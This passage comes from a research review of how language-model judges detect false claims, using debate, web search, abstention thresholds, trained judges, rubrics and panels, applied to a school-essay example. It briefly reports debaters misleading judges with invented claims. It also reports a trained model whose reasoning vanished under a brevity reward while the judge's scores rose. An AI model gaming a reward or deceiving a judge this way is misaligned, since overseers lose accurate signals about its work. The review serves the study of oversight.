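| Judge | Own beliefs | Assigned beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
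| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Only three of these ten changes are statistically significant, and all three are gains: GPT-5.2 with its own beliefs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with assigned ones. The three small open models all became less accurate when they used their own beliefs. Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

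The paper's title is therefore a little too sweeping, since some models did correct their judgments. With their own beliefs, the five proprietary models were also right more often than people after the debate (79 to 96% of the time, compared with 58%), though the title could give the opposite impression. People gained more from the debate, but the models already knew most of the answers.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief. The models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so the debate gave them little new information. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold the wrong belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate. But the results for assigned beliefs are harder to interpret, because the prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective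 and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may have been following instructions rather than failing to understand the evidence.

The researchers also suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. That would explain the small models' losses. It fits the larger models' results less well, because GPT-5.2 gained and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't, even though GPT-5.2 is probably closer to the debater in ability.

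There is no sign that the truth has a built-in advantage over lies when copies of one model argue among themselves, though the evidence comes from small panels and is weak. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges discussed the question after reading the debate. A judge who was the only one assigned the correct belief switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was the only one assigned the incorrect belief switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models.

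*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had already tested how human and model judges with mainstream or sceptical starting beliefs assessed disputed factual claims. As Carro and colleagues describe it, debate did better than a single adviser, although people gained less than in the newer experiment. Models with a human persona were more accurate than both the people and the models without one. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, assigning beliefs lowered the models' accuracy to about the human level. The effect of a role may depend on how strongly the judge is instructed to ignore what it knows.

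### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the judge could see, whether the quotations were checked, how capable the judge was and whether the debaters had trained. In the table, "nothing hidden" means the judge had the same material as the debaters.

| Experiment | Source | Quotation check | Judge's ability | Debaters trained | Effect of debate on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
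| Science-fiction stories | Hidden | Yes | Equal to or below the debaters' | No | Large gain |
| Hidden articles | Hidden | Yes | Equal to or below the debaters' | No | Gain, except for the weakest judge |
| General knowledge, science, maths and logic | Nothing hidden | No | Equal to or below the debaters' | No | Small gain, no change or loss |
| Maths, with training | Nothing hidden | No | Below the solver's after some training | Yes | Stays accurate for longer |
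| Little-known science, people | None supplied | No | Non-experts | No | Moderate gain |
| Little-known science, models | None supplied | No | Below the debaters', by varying amounts | No | Mixed |

Debate helped judges most when it gave them information from the source that they couldn't get any other way. But every judge in the 2024 comparison did better reading the article than hearing a debate about it, so hearing an opponent is mainly a substitute for reading the source. An opponent could be useful when the source is too long for the judge to read or when only the debaters have access to it.

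The effect of the quotation check is harder to separate from the effect of access, because the experiments with the clearest gains had both a hidden source and a check. Unchecked arguments still helped people somewhat when they judged little-known science, so a check isn't strictly necessary. But even in the most accurate group, only 63% of people chose the right statement after reading a debate, and Khan and colleagues' judges did worse when the debaters couldn't quote the story.

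A judge has to know less than the debaters to learn anything from them, but it also has to know enough to assess what they say. GPT-3.5 benefited from a debate when Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't because GPT-3.5 had more to learn, not because it was the better judge. A school that already uses a strong model to mark essays may therefore gain little from adding a critic of the same strength, unless the critic has a search tool or some other source of information.

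Training makes the other conditions more important because it can make an opponent better at both finding flaws and inventing them. Models that haven't been trained to debate are often poor liars, since their developers have usually trained them to be honest. Khan and colleagues found that their untrained debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Experiments with such debaters may therefore underestimate how often a determined opponent could mislead a judge.

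All of these experiments measured whether the judge picked the right answer, not whether it noticed a particular false claim. A judge that picks the right answer gets full credit even if the debater defending it invented a statistic. Researchers could measure detection directly by planting errors and comparing how often the judge catches them with and without an opponent, as long as they also included bogus objections to true claims.

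For the school essay, a critic would probably help most with the contradiction about attendance, because it could quote both sentences and a program could confirm that they appear in the essay. It could help with the claim about the body clock only if it knew the subject better than the judge. For the invented study by Harmon and Ellery, the critic would need to search for the reference and show the judge what it found. The pupil also isn't there to answer, so the judge would see a single reply that nobody has challenged. The weakened judge believed invented quotations in that set-up. A fairer system would have another model defend the essay, although that model might defend the invented study too.

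## Which changes make a judge more accurate?

A debate opponent helps a judge mainly by supplying information the judge lacks, and a search tool can do that without a debate. Developers can also train the judge, change how it converts its assessment into a score, or add more judges. Search has the clearest effect on factual errors. Several of the other changes mainly make verdicts more consistent, which doesn't always make them more accurate.

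### Checking claims one at a time

A judge that reads an essay in one go may miss a false sentence. Checking claim by claim forces it to reach a verdict on every statement. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) describes FActScore, a 2023 method that splits a text into atomic facts (statements that each make a single claim) and checks each one against a knowledge source. SAFE, from 2024, rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, then checks it by searching the web. For example, it would change "Attendance rose in every year group" to "Attendance rose in every year group at Northfield High when the first bell moved from 7.30 to 9.00".

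A checker's verdicts depend on which sources it searches. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles written by AI, reports that Wikipedia omits 43% of the articles' subjects and that open web searches bring in low-quality pages. The study's checker searches 133 vetted websites, which probably wouldn't include a local school's attendance records.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested a judge with a search tool on answers containing planted errors. GPT-4o mini wrote pairs of long factual answers, and the researchers manually added factual errors to one answer in each pair. A fact-checker modelled on SAFE checked both answers before the judge chose between them. The table shows how often GPT-4o, as the judge, chose the answer without the added errors.

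| Instructions to the judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better text | 63% | 81% |
| Long instructions, including writing its own answer first | 78% | 80% |

Search added 18 points in one row and only 2 in the other. The two rows have nearly the same results with search because the system almost always used its fact-checker in this test rather than the original prompt. A better prompt alone could therefore provide most of the gain at much lower cost. Human annotators who picked a side chose the sound answer 77% of the time.

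GPT-4o may have known many of these facts already. A search tool should help more when the judge doesn't know the facts, as with the local news stories that GPT-4o failed on in Yao and colleagues' study, but this experiment didn't separate familiar facts from obscure ones.

Tools that run code had a larger effect. When judges had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a competitive programming problem, the tool raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 31% to 71% and that of the judge with long instructions from 38% to 72%. Without the tool, the judges chose the wrong program more often than not, possibly because GPT-4 had written the wrong ones and the judges favoured its style. But on school maths problems chosen for their difficulty, the judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the judge with long instructions and no tool did better. On simple programming tasks,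 where the judges were already over 97% accurate, the tool lowered accuracy by up to 9 points.

Findeis and colleagues read 30 cases in which the system chose wrongly. In 9, it had used the wrong tool, such as fact-checking when the issue was whether to refuse a dangerous request. In 18, the judge was wrong with or without the tool. The system also relies on the language model to decide whether a web page is trustworthy.

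### Searching again, or giving up

One search often isn't enough, so *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) lets the judge search repeatedly. In each round, the judge writes a query, summarizes up to three results, and notes whether they support the answer, contradict it or leave the question open. It uses this note to write the next query. After a fixed number of rounds, it gives its verdict.

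Access to search raised GPT-4o mini's agreement with human raters from a Cohen's kappa of 0.38 to 0.70 when it judged its own answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Without search, judges tended to accept wrong answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, search made little difference and slightly lowered some scores. In a review of 100 verdicts that differed from the human ones, the judge had misunderstood the question and searched for the wrong thing in 23, and the evidence was incomplete in 15.

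These models are old, and the answers are short. The method would also be expensive to use on a long essay. If the judge ran three rounds per claim, each claim would need three searches and ten model calls (three per round and one for the verdict), so an essay with 40 claims would need 400 calls.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the same researchers later limited web searches to cases where the judge is unsure. The judge first answers from memory. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it searches the web and tries again. If its uncertainty is still above a second threshold, it gives no verdict and marks the case for a person to review.

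The program sets the thresholds using answers whose correctness is already known. The user picks an error limit, such as 20%, and the program finds the thresholds that let the judge decide as many cases as possible while the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its error rate stays below that limit. If the judge gets 15 of 100 accepted verdicts wrong, the upper end is about 22%, so those thresholds fail the 20% limit. If it gets 150 of 1,000 wrong, the upper end is about 17%, so they pass.

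With a 20% limit, the small Qwen3-8B could decide 7% of cases on one set of questions without search and 82% with it. Stricter limits left many more cases for people to decide. The table shows the share Qwen3-8B decided with search on two other sets.

| Error limit | Trivia questions | Questions that combine several facts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 4% |
| 20% | 100% | 74% |

A 20% error limit would be too loose for essays, because it would allow about eight wrong verdicts in an essay with 40 claims. A 5% limit would allow two, but this judge could then decide almost none of the harder questions. Larger judges would presumably decide more of them.

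Measured error rates stayed within the limit in every combination of judge, question set and answering model. However, errors were measured against the verdicts of another small model, which could have been wrong. Error rates also stayed within the limit when Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches three months later, even though more than half of the web pages had changed. They didn't carry out the human review, so the study doesn't show how well people would handle the cases passed to them.

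### Training a judge to reason

A judge can also learn to work through a problem before giving its verdict. In training on checkable judgments, it sees two answers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. A program that knows which answer is right rewards a correct pick:

reward = 1 if the judge picks the right answer, 0 if it doesn't

Training on many examples makes the judge more likely to reason in ways that led to correct picks, and nobody has to write example reasoning for it to copy. *JURIST* (2026) trains a judge this way on computer code, where running each program against a set of tests shows which one works. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains judges to write and run their own code while they reason.

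Researchers disagree about whether a judge needs a teacher to learn from. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that learning from a stronger judge's reasoning was essential. In the experiments with code, a small judge trained without a teacher's examples scored 1.2% higher than one trained with them. The difference may come from the tasks, because a program's output gives the judge firmer feedback than is available for the open-ended writing in the first study.

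A judge described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) scored 88.3% on JudgeBench and 90.8% on RM-Bench. According to *JudgePanel* (2026), JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and is not swayed by differences in style.

Small decisions about scoring can change these results. When replies were capped at 4,096 tokens, the same judge's JudgeBench score fell to 83.7% because it sometimes ran out of space before reaching a verdict. *JudgePanel* excludes replies without a readable verdict, so its scores would not reflect most of these failures.

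Both scores are averages over all the questions, so they don't measure how often the judge catches a false claim. A judge trained mainly on maths and code could score well overall and still miss false claims about sleep research.

A high score also doesn't make a judge safe to use for training other models. This judge's developers used it to reward another model, without giving the judge access to that model's reasoning. When they added a bonus for brevity, the model's reasoning shrank from an average of 6,020 characters to none, while the scores the judge gave it went up. A milder brevity target still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's score on AIME, a maths competition, by more than 25 points.

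### Fixing the criteria in advance

Feng and colleagues tested several remedies with a set of their own, confusingly also called SAGE. It has six answers to each of 650 questions, which makes 15 pairs per question, and the judge sees every pair in both orders:

inconsistency = pairs in which the two verdicts disagree / 15

The measure can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, but a judge that always preferred the longer text would get a perfect score of 0, however often it was wrong. Still, among 13 models, those with more inconsistent verdicts also made more errors on a benchmark with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89).

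The table shows the effect on hard pairs, in which one model wrote all six answers.

| Change | Effect on inconsistency |
|---|---|
| The judge writes a rubric for the question first | 16% lower |
| Extra training, best case (M-Prometheus-7B) | 35% lower |
| Extra training, worst case (JudgeLRM-3B) | 10% higher |
| Panel of three strong models, against its best member | 2% lower |
| Panel of three weaker models, against its best member | 4% lower |
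| Discussion between agents built on Qwen3-4B | 69% higher |

The rubric helps because a judge without one may change its criteria from pair to pair, preferring one answer for its detail and the next for its brevity. Writing the rubric once per question and reusing it prevents this and takes one extra call. But the judge can still write a poor rubric, and if it leaves out whether the sources exist, the judge will ignore invented studies more consistently than it would without a rubric.

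Five of the six specially trained judges were more consistent than the models they came from. The researchers suspect that the sixth copied human biases in its training examples. Choosing a stronger model would have helped more than training a weak one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an inconsistency of 0.250 with no special training as a judge, while the best of the six trained judges had 0.440.

Discussion seemed to help the larger Qwen3-30B on hard pairs, lowering its inconsistency from 0.649 to 0.518. But the study's main results list that model's inconsistency without discussion as 0.413, and by that figure discussion made it worse too.

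### Keeping more of the judge's opinion

A judge's scores can also conflict with its direct comparisons. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that a judge comparing two answers may prefer one even though it scored them equally, or may even prefer the one it scored lower. Its comparisons may also go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

They blame some of this on coarse scales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge considers a 4 the likeliest mark for both a sound essay and a flawed copy. For the sound essay it gives a 4 a probability of 90% and a 3 a probability of 10%. For the flawed copy, the probabilities are 60% and 40%. Both get a 4, and the judge's doubt disappears. The repair uses the average instead:

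score = sum of (each possible mark × its probability)

The sound essay now gets 3.9 and the flawed one 3.6. In the full method, the judge also marks out of 100, and the result is converted back to the original scale. For comparisons, the method totals the probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) over both presentation orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. Under the usual method, the result is a tie whenever the two orders give different winners.

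The table shows results before and after the repair.

| Judge | Score conflicts with comparison | Sets of five answers with inconsistent comparisons | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Consistency improved much more than accuracy, and both improved partly because scores with decimals are rarely equal. When a judge gives two answers the same score but prefers one of them, that counts as a conflict. A tie also counts as an error when one answer is better, so even breaking ties at random would make some comparisons correct.

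The method needs no training and little extra computation, but it needs the probability the judge gives each possible mark, which not every provider supplies. It might also help when a judge notices a flaw but leaves the mark unchanged, because a slight doubt would lower the score slightly. That is only a guess, since Wang and colleagues didn't plant errors in otherwise sound texts. The method wouldn't help if the judge never noticed the flaw.

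In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave scores that conflicted with its comparisons in 58.8% of cases, twice the rate of ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. Reasoning helps a judge if the training includes judging, but skill at mathematical reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model good at marking essays.

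### What a panel adds

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If all three make the same errors, accuracy stays at 70%. Real judges fall in between. If they behaved identically on 39% of the items and independently on the rest, the majority would be right 0.39 × 70% + 0.61 × 78.4% = 75.1% of the time.

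That 39% matches the average correlation between judges' errors that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

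The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

The result matters for essays because the judges shared a tendency to report contradictions that weren't there, and voting can't remove a false report that every judge makes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and about half of their errors on those items were false reports of a contradiction.

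A panel is still useful when a user has no labelled examples to show which judge is best, because its accuracy was 4.5 points higher than the nine judges' average of 67.5%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so disagreement is a reasonable signal for sending a case to a person. However, Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings, and a panel might do better on clearer cases.

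### Advocates, jurors and discussion

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) tests a more elaborate panel, in which advocates argue for each of two answers, a judge scores their arguments, and a jury votes. The faster version uses three advocates per answer and one round. The slower version uses one advocate per answer, who revises the argument over several rounds until the scores settle or the budget runs out. Every role used GPT-4-Turbo, now an old model. The table shows agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench.

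| Method | Agreement | Tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 850 |
| ChatEval, an earlier discussion system | 78.2% | 2,800 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 3,050 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3% | 4,650 |

The last 1.2 points took 50% more tokens. Most of the gain over a single judge came from adding jurors. Going from one to five raised agreement from 72.5% to 81.3%, and giving them personas, such as a retired ethics professor or a social worker, raised it to 85.1%. The lone juror did no better than the single judge, so these figures are not evidence that the advocates' arguments helped by themselves.

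Harrasse and colleagues report that personas added 5.7 points on subjective tasks but only 0.5 on objective ones, such as maths and factual questions. The breakdown is questionable, since it gives the full system about 81% on both kinds of task, which can't average to 85.1%. Still, it makes sense that a persona would change how a juror weighs an essay without giving it new information. Five personas may judge style and argument more like a group of people would, but they all run on GPT-4-Turbo, so they will all lack the same information about whether a cited study exists.

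Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, tested discussion among judges, without advocates. Seven copies of a model judged an item separately, read one another's replies and judged again, for up to ten rounds. The researchers compared this method with a single judge and with a simple vote among seven copies.

| Test | Model | Single judge | Vote | Discussion |
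|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.7% | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.0% | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.5% | 72.0% | 74.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 53.9% | 55.3% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.7% | 81.5% | 82.3% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7% | 81.8% | 74.0% |

Most differences between voting and discussion could be chance, since the margins of error are two to four points. The 7.8-point loss on BIG-Bench is less likely to be. After a few rounds, the seven copies were usually all correct or all incorrect, so discussion can spread an error as well as correct one. It also removes the disagreement that a user could have taken as a sign to call in a person.

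To save computation, the researchers stopped the discussion once the spread of correct verdicts had barely changed for two rounds. Discussions ended after two to eight rounds, and stopping early lowered accuracy by at most about one point. But the rule depends on how many judges are correct, which nobody knows for a new essay. A school would have to find a suitable number of rounds using essays with known flaws, then use that number for the rest. Even five rounds with seven judges take at least 35 replies, compared with seven for a vote.

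### A procedure for the school essay

The following steps combine remedies that researchers have mostly tested separately, and on other kinds of text.

1. **List the claims.** The judge splits the essay into single claims and keeps the dates, figures, negations and speakers. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), which checks answers against retrieved documents, has similar instructions but leaves out citations. On this essay, that would reduce the sentence about Harmon and Ellery to "a later start raised grades by 18 per cent", and the invented study would disappear from the list. The judge should therefore list the study's existence as a claim of its own. That addition is an inference, not a tested step.

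2. **Compare the claims with one another.** Checking each claim against the web can't reveal that two of them conflict. The judge looks for pairs that can't both be true, then rereads each pair with the sentences around it. As Sami and colleagues' work on staff policies supports the second reading, which removed most of the false alarms. Nobody has shown the same for essays.

3. **Look up facts and sources.** The evidence is most direct here, from the planted errors in long answers and the tests on short ones. References need a search of publication databases as well as the web.

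4. **Record each finding with quotations.** The judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided, and quotes both the essay and the source. A program can confirm that the quotations are real. Evidence from debates and from judges that had to cite their source supports this, though requiring citations reduced false alarms only slightly.

5. **Compute the mark by rule.** A fixed rule stops the judge from noting a flaw and then excusing it, but its effect on essay marks is untested. The instructions in *AJ-Bench* (2026) give a score of 0 if any claim is wrong or unverifiable. That would be far too harsh for essays, because a true statement about a small school may be impossible to verify. Undecided claims shouldn't cost marks.

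6. **Send doubtful cases to a person.** Tests on short answers support using the judge's uncertainty to choose these cases. Disagreement within a panel is a cruder signal that needs no access to probabilities.

For the school essay, the record might look like this:

| Claim | Finding | Evidence to record | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "attendance rose in every year group" | Conflicts with another claim | "the fall in attendance among Northfield's oldest pupils" | Apply the rule |
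| "the body clock shifts earlier at puberty" | Contradicted | A sentence from a textbook saying that it shifts later | Apply the rule |
| Harmon and Ellery published a study in 2019 | Undecided | The databases searched, with no match | Send to a person |
| The first bell moved "from 7.30 to 9.00" | Undecided | No public record found | No deduction |

A search found neither the study nor the change to the first bell, but only the study is sent to a human reviewer. A published paper should leave a record, so its absence is suspicious, while a school timetable may leave none. The reviewer can ask the pupil for a copy of the paper. If the pupil provides one, the reviewer still has to check that it reports the 18 per cent figure. If the pupil doesn't, the earlier rule for an invented central source caps the mark at 4.
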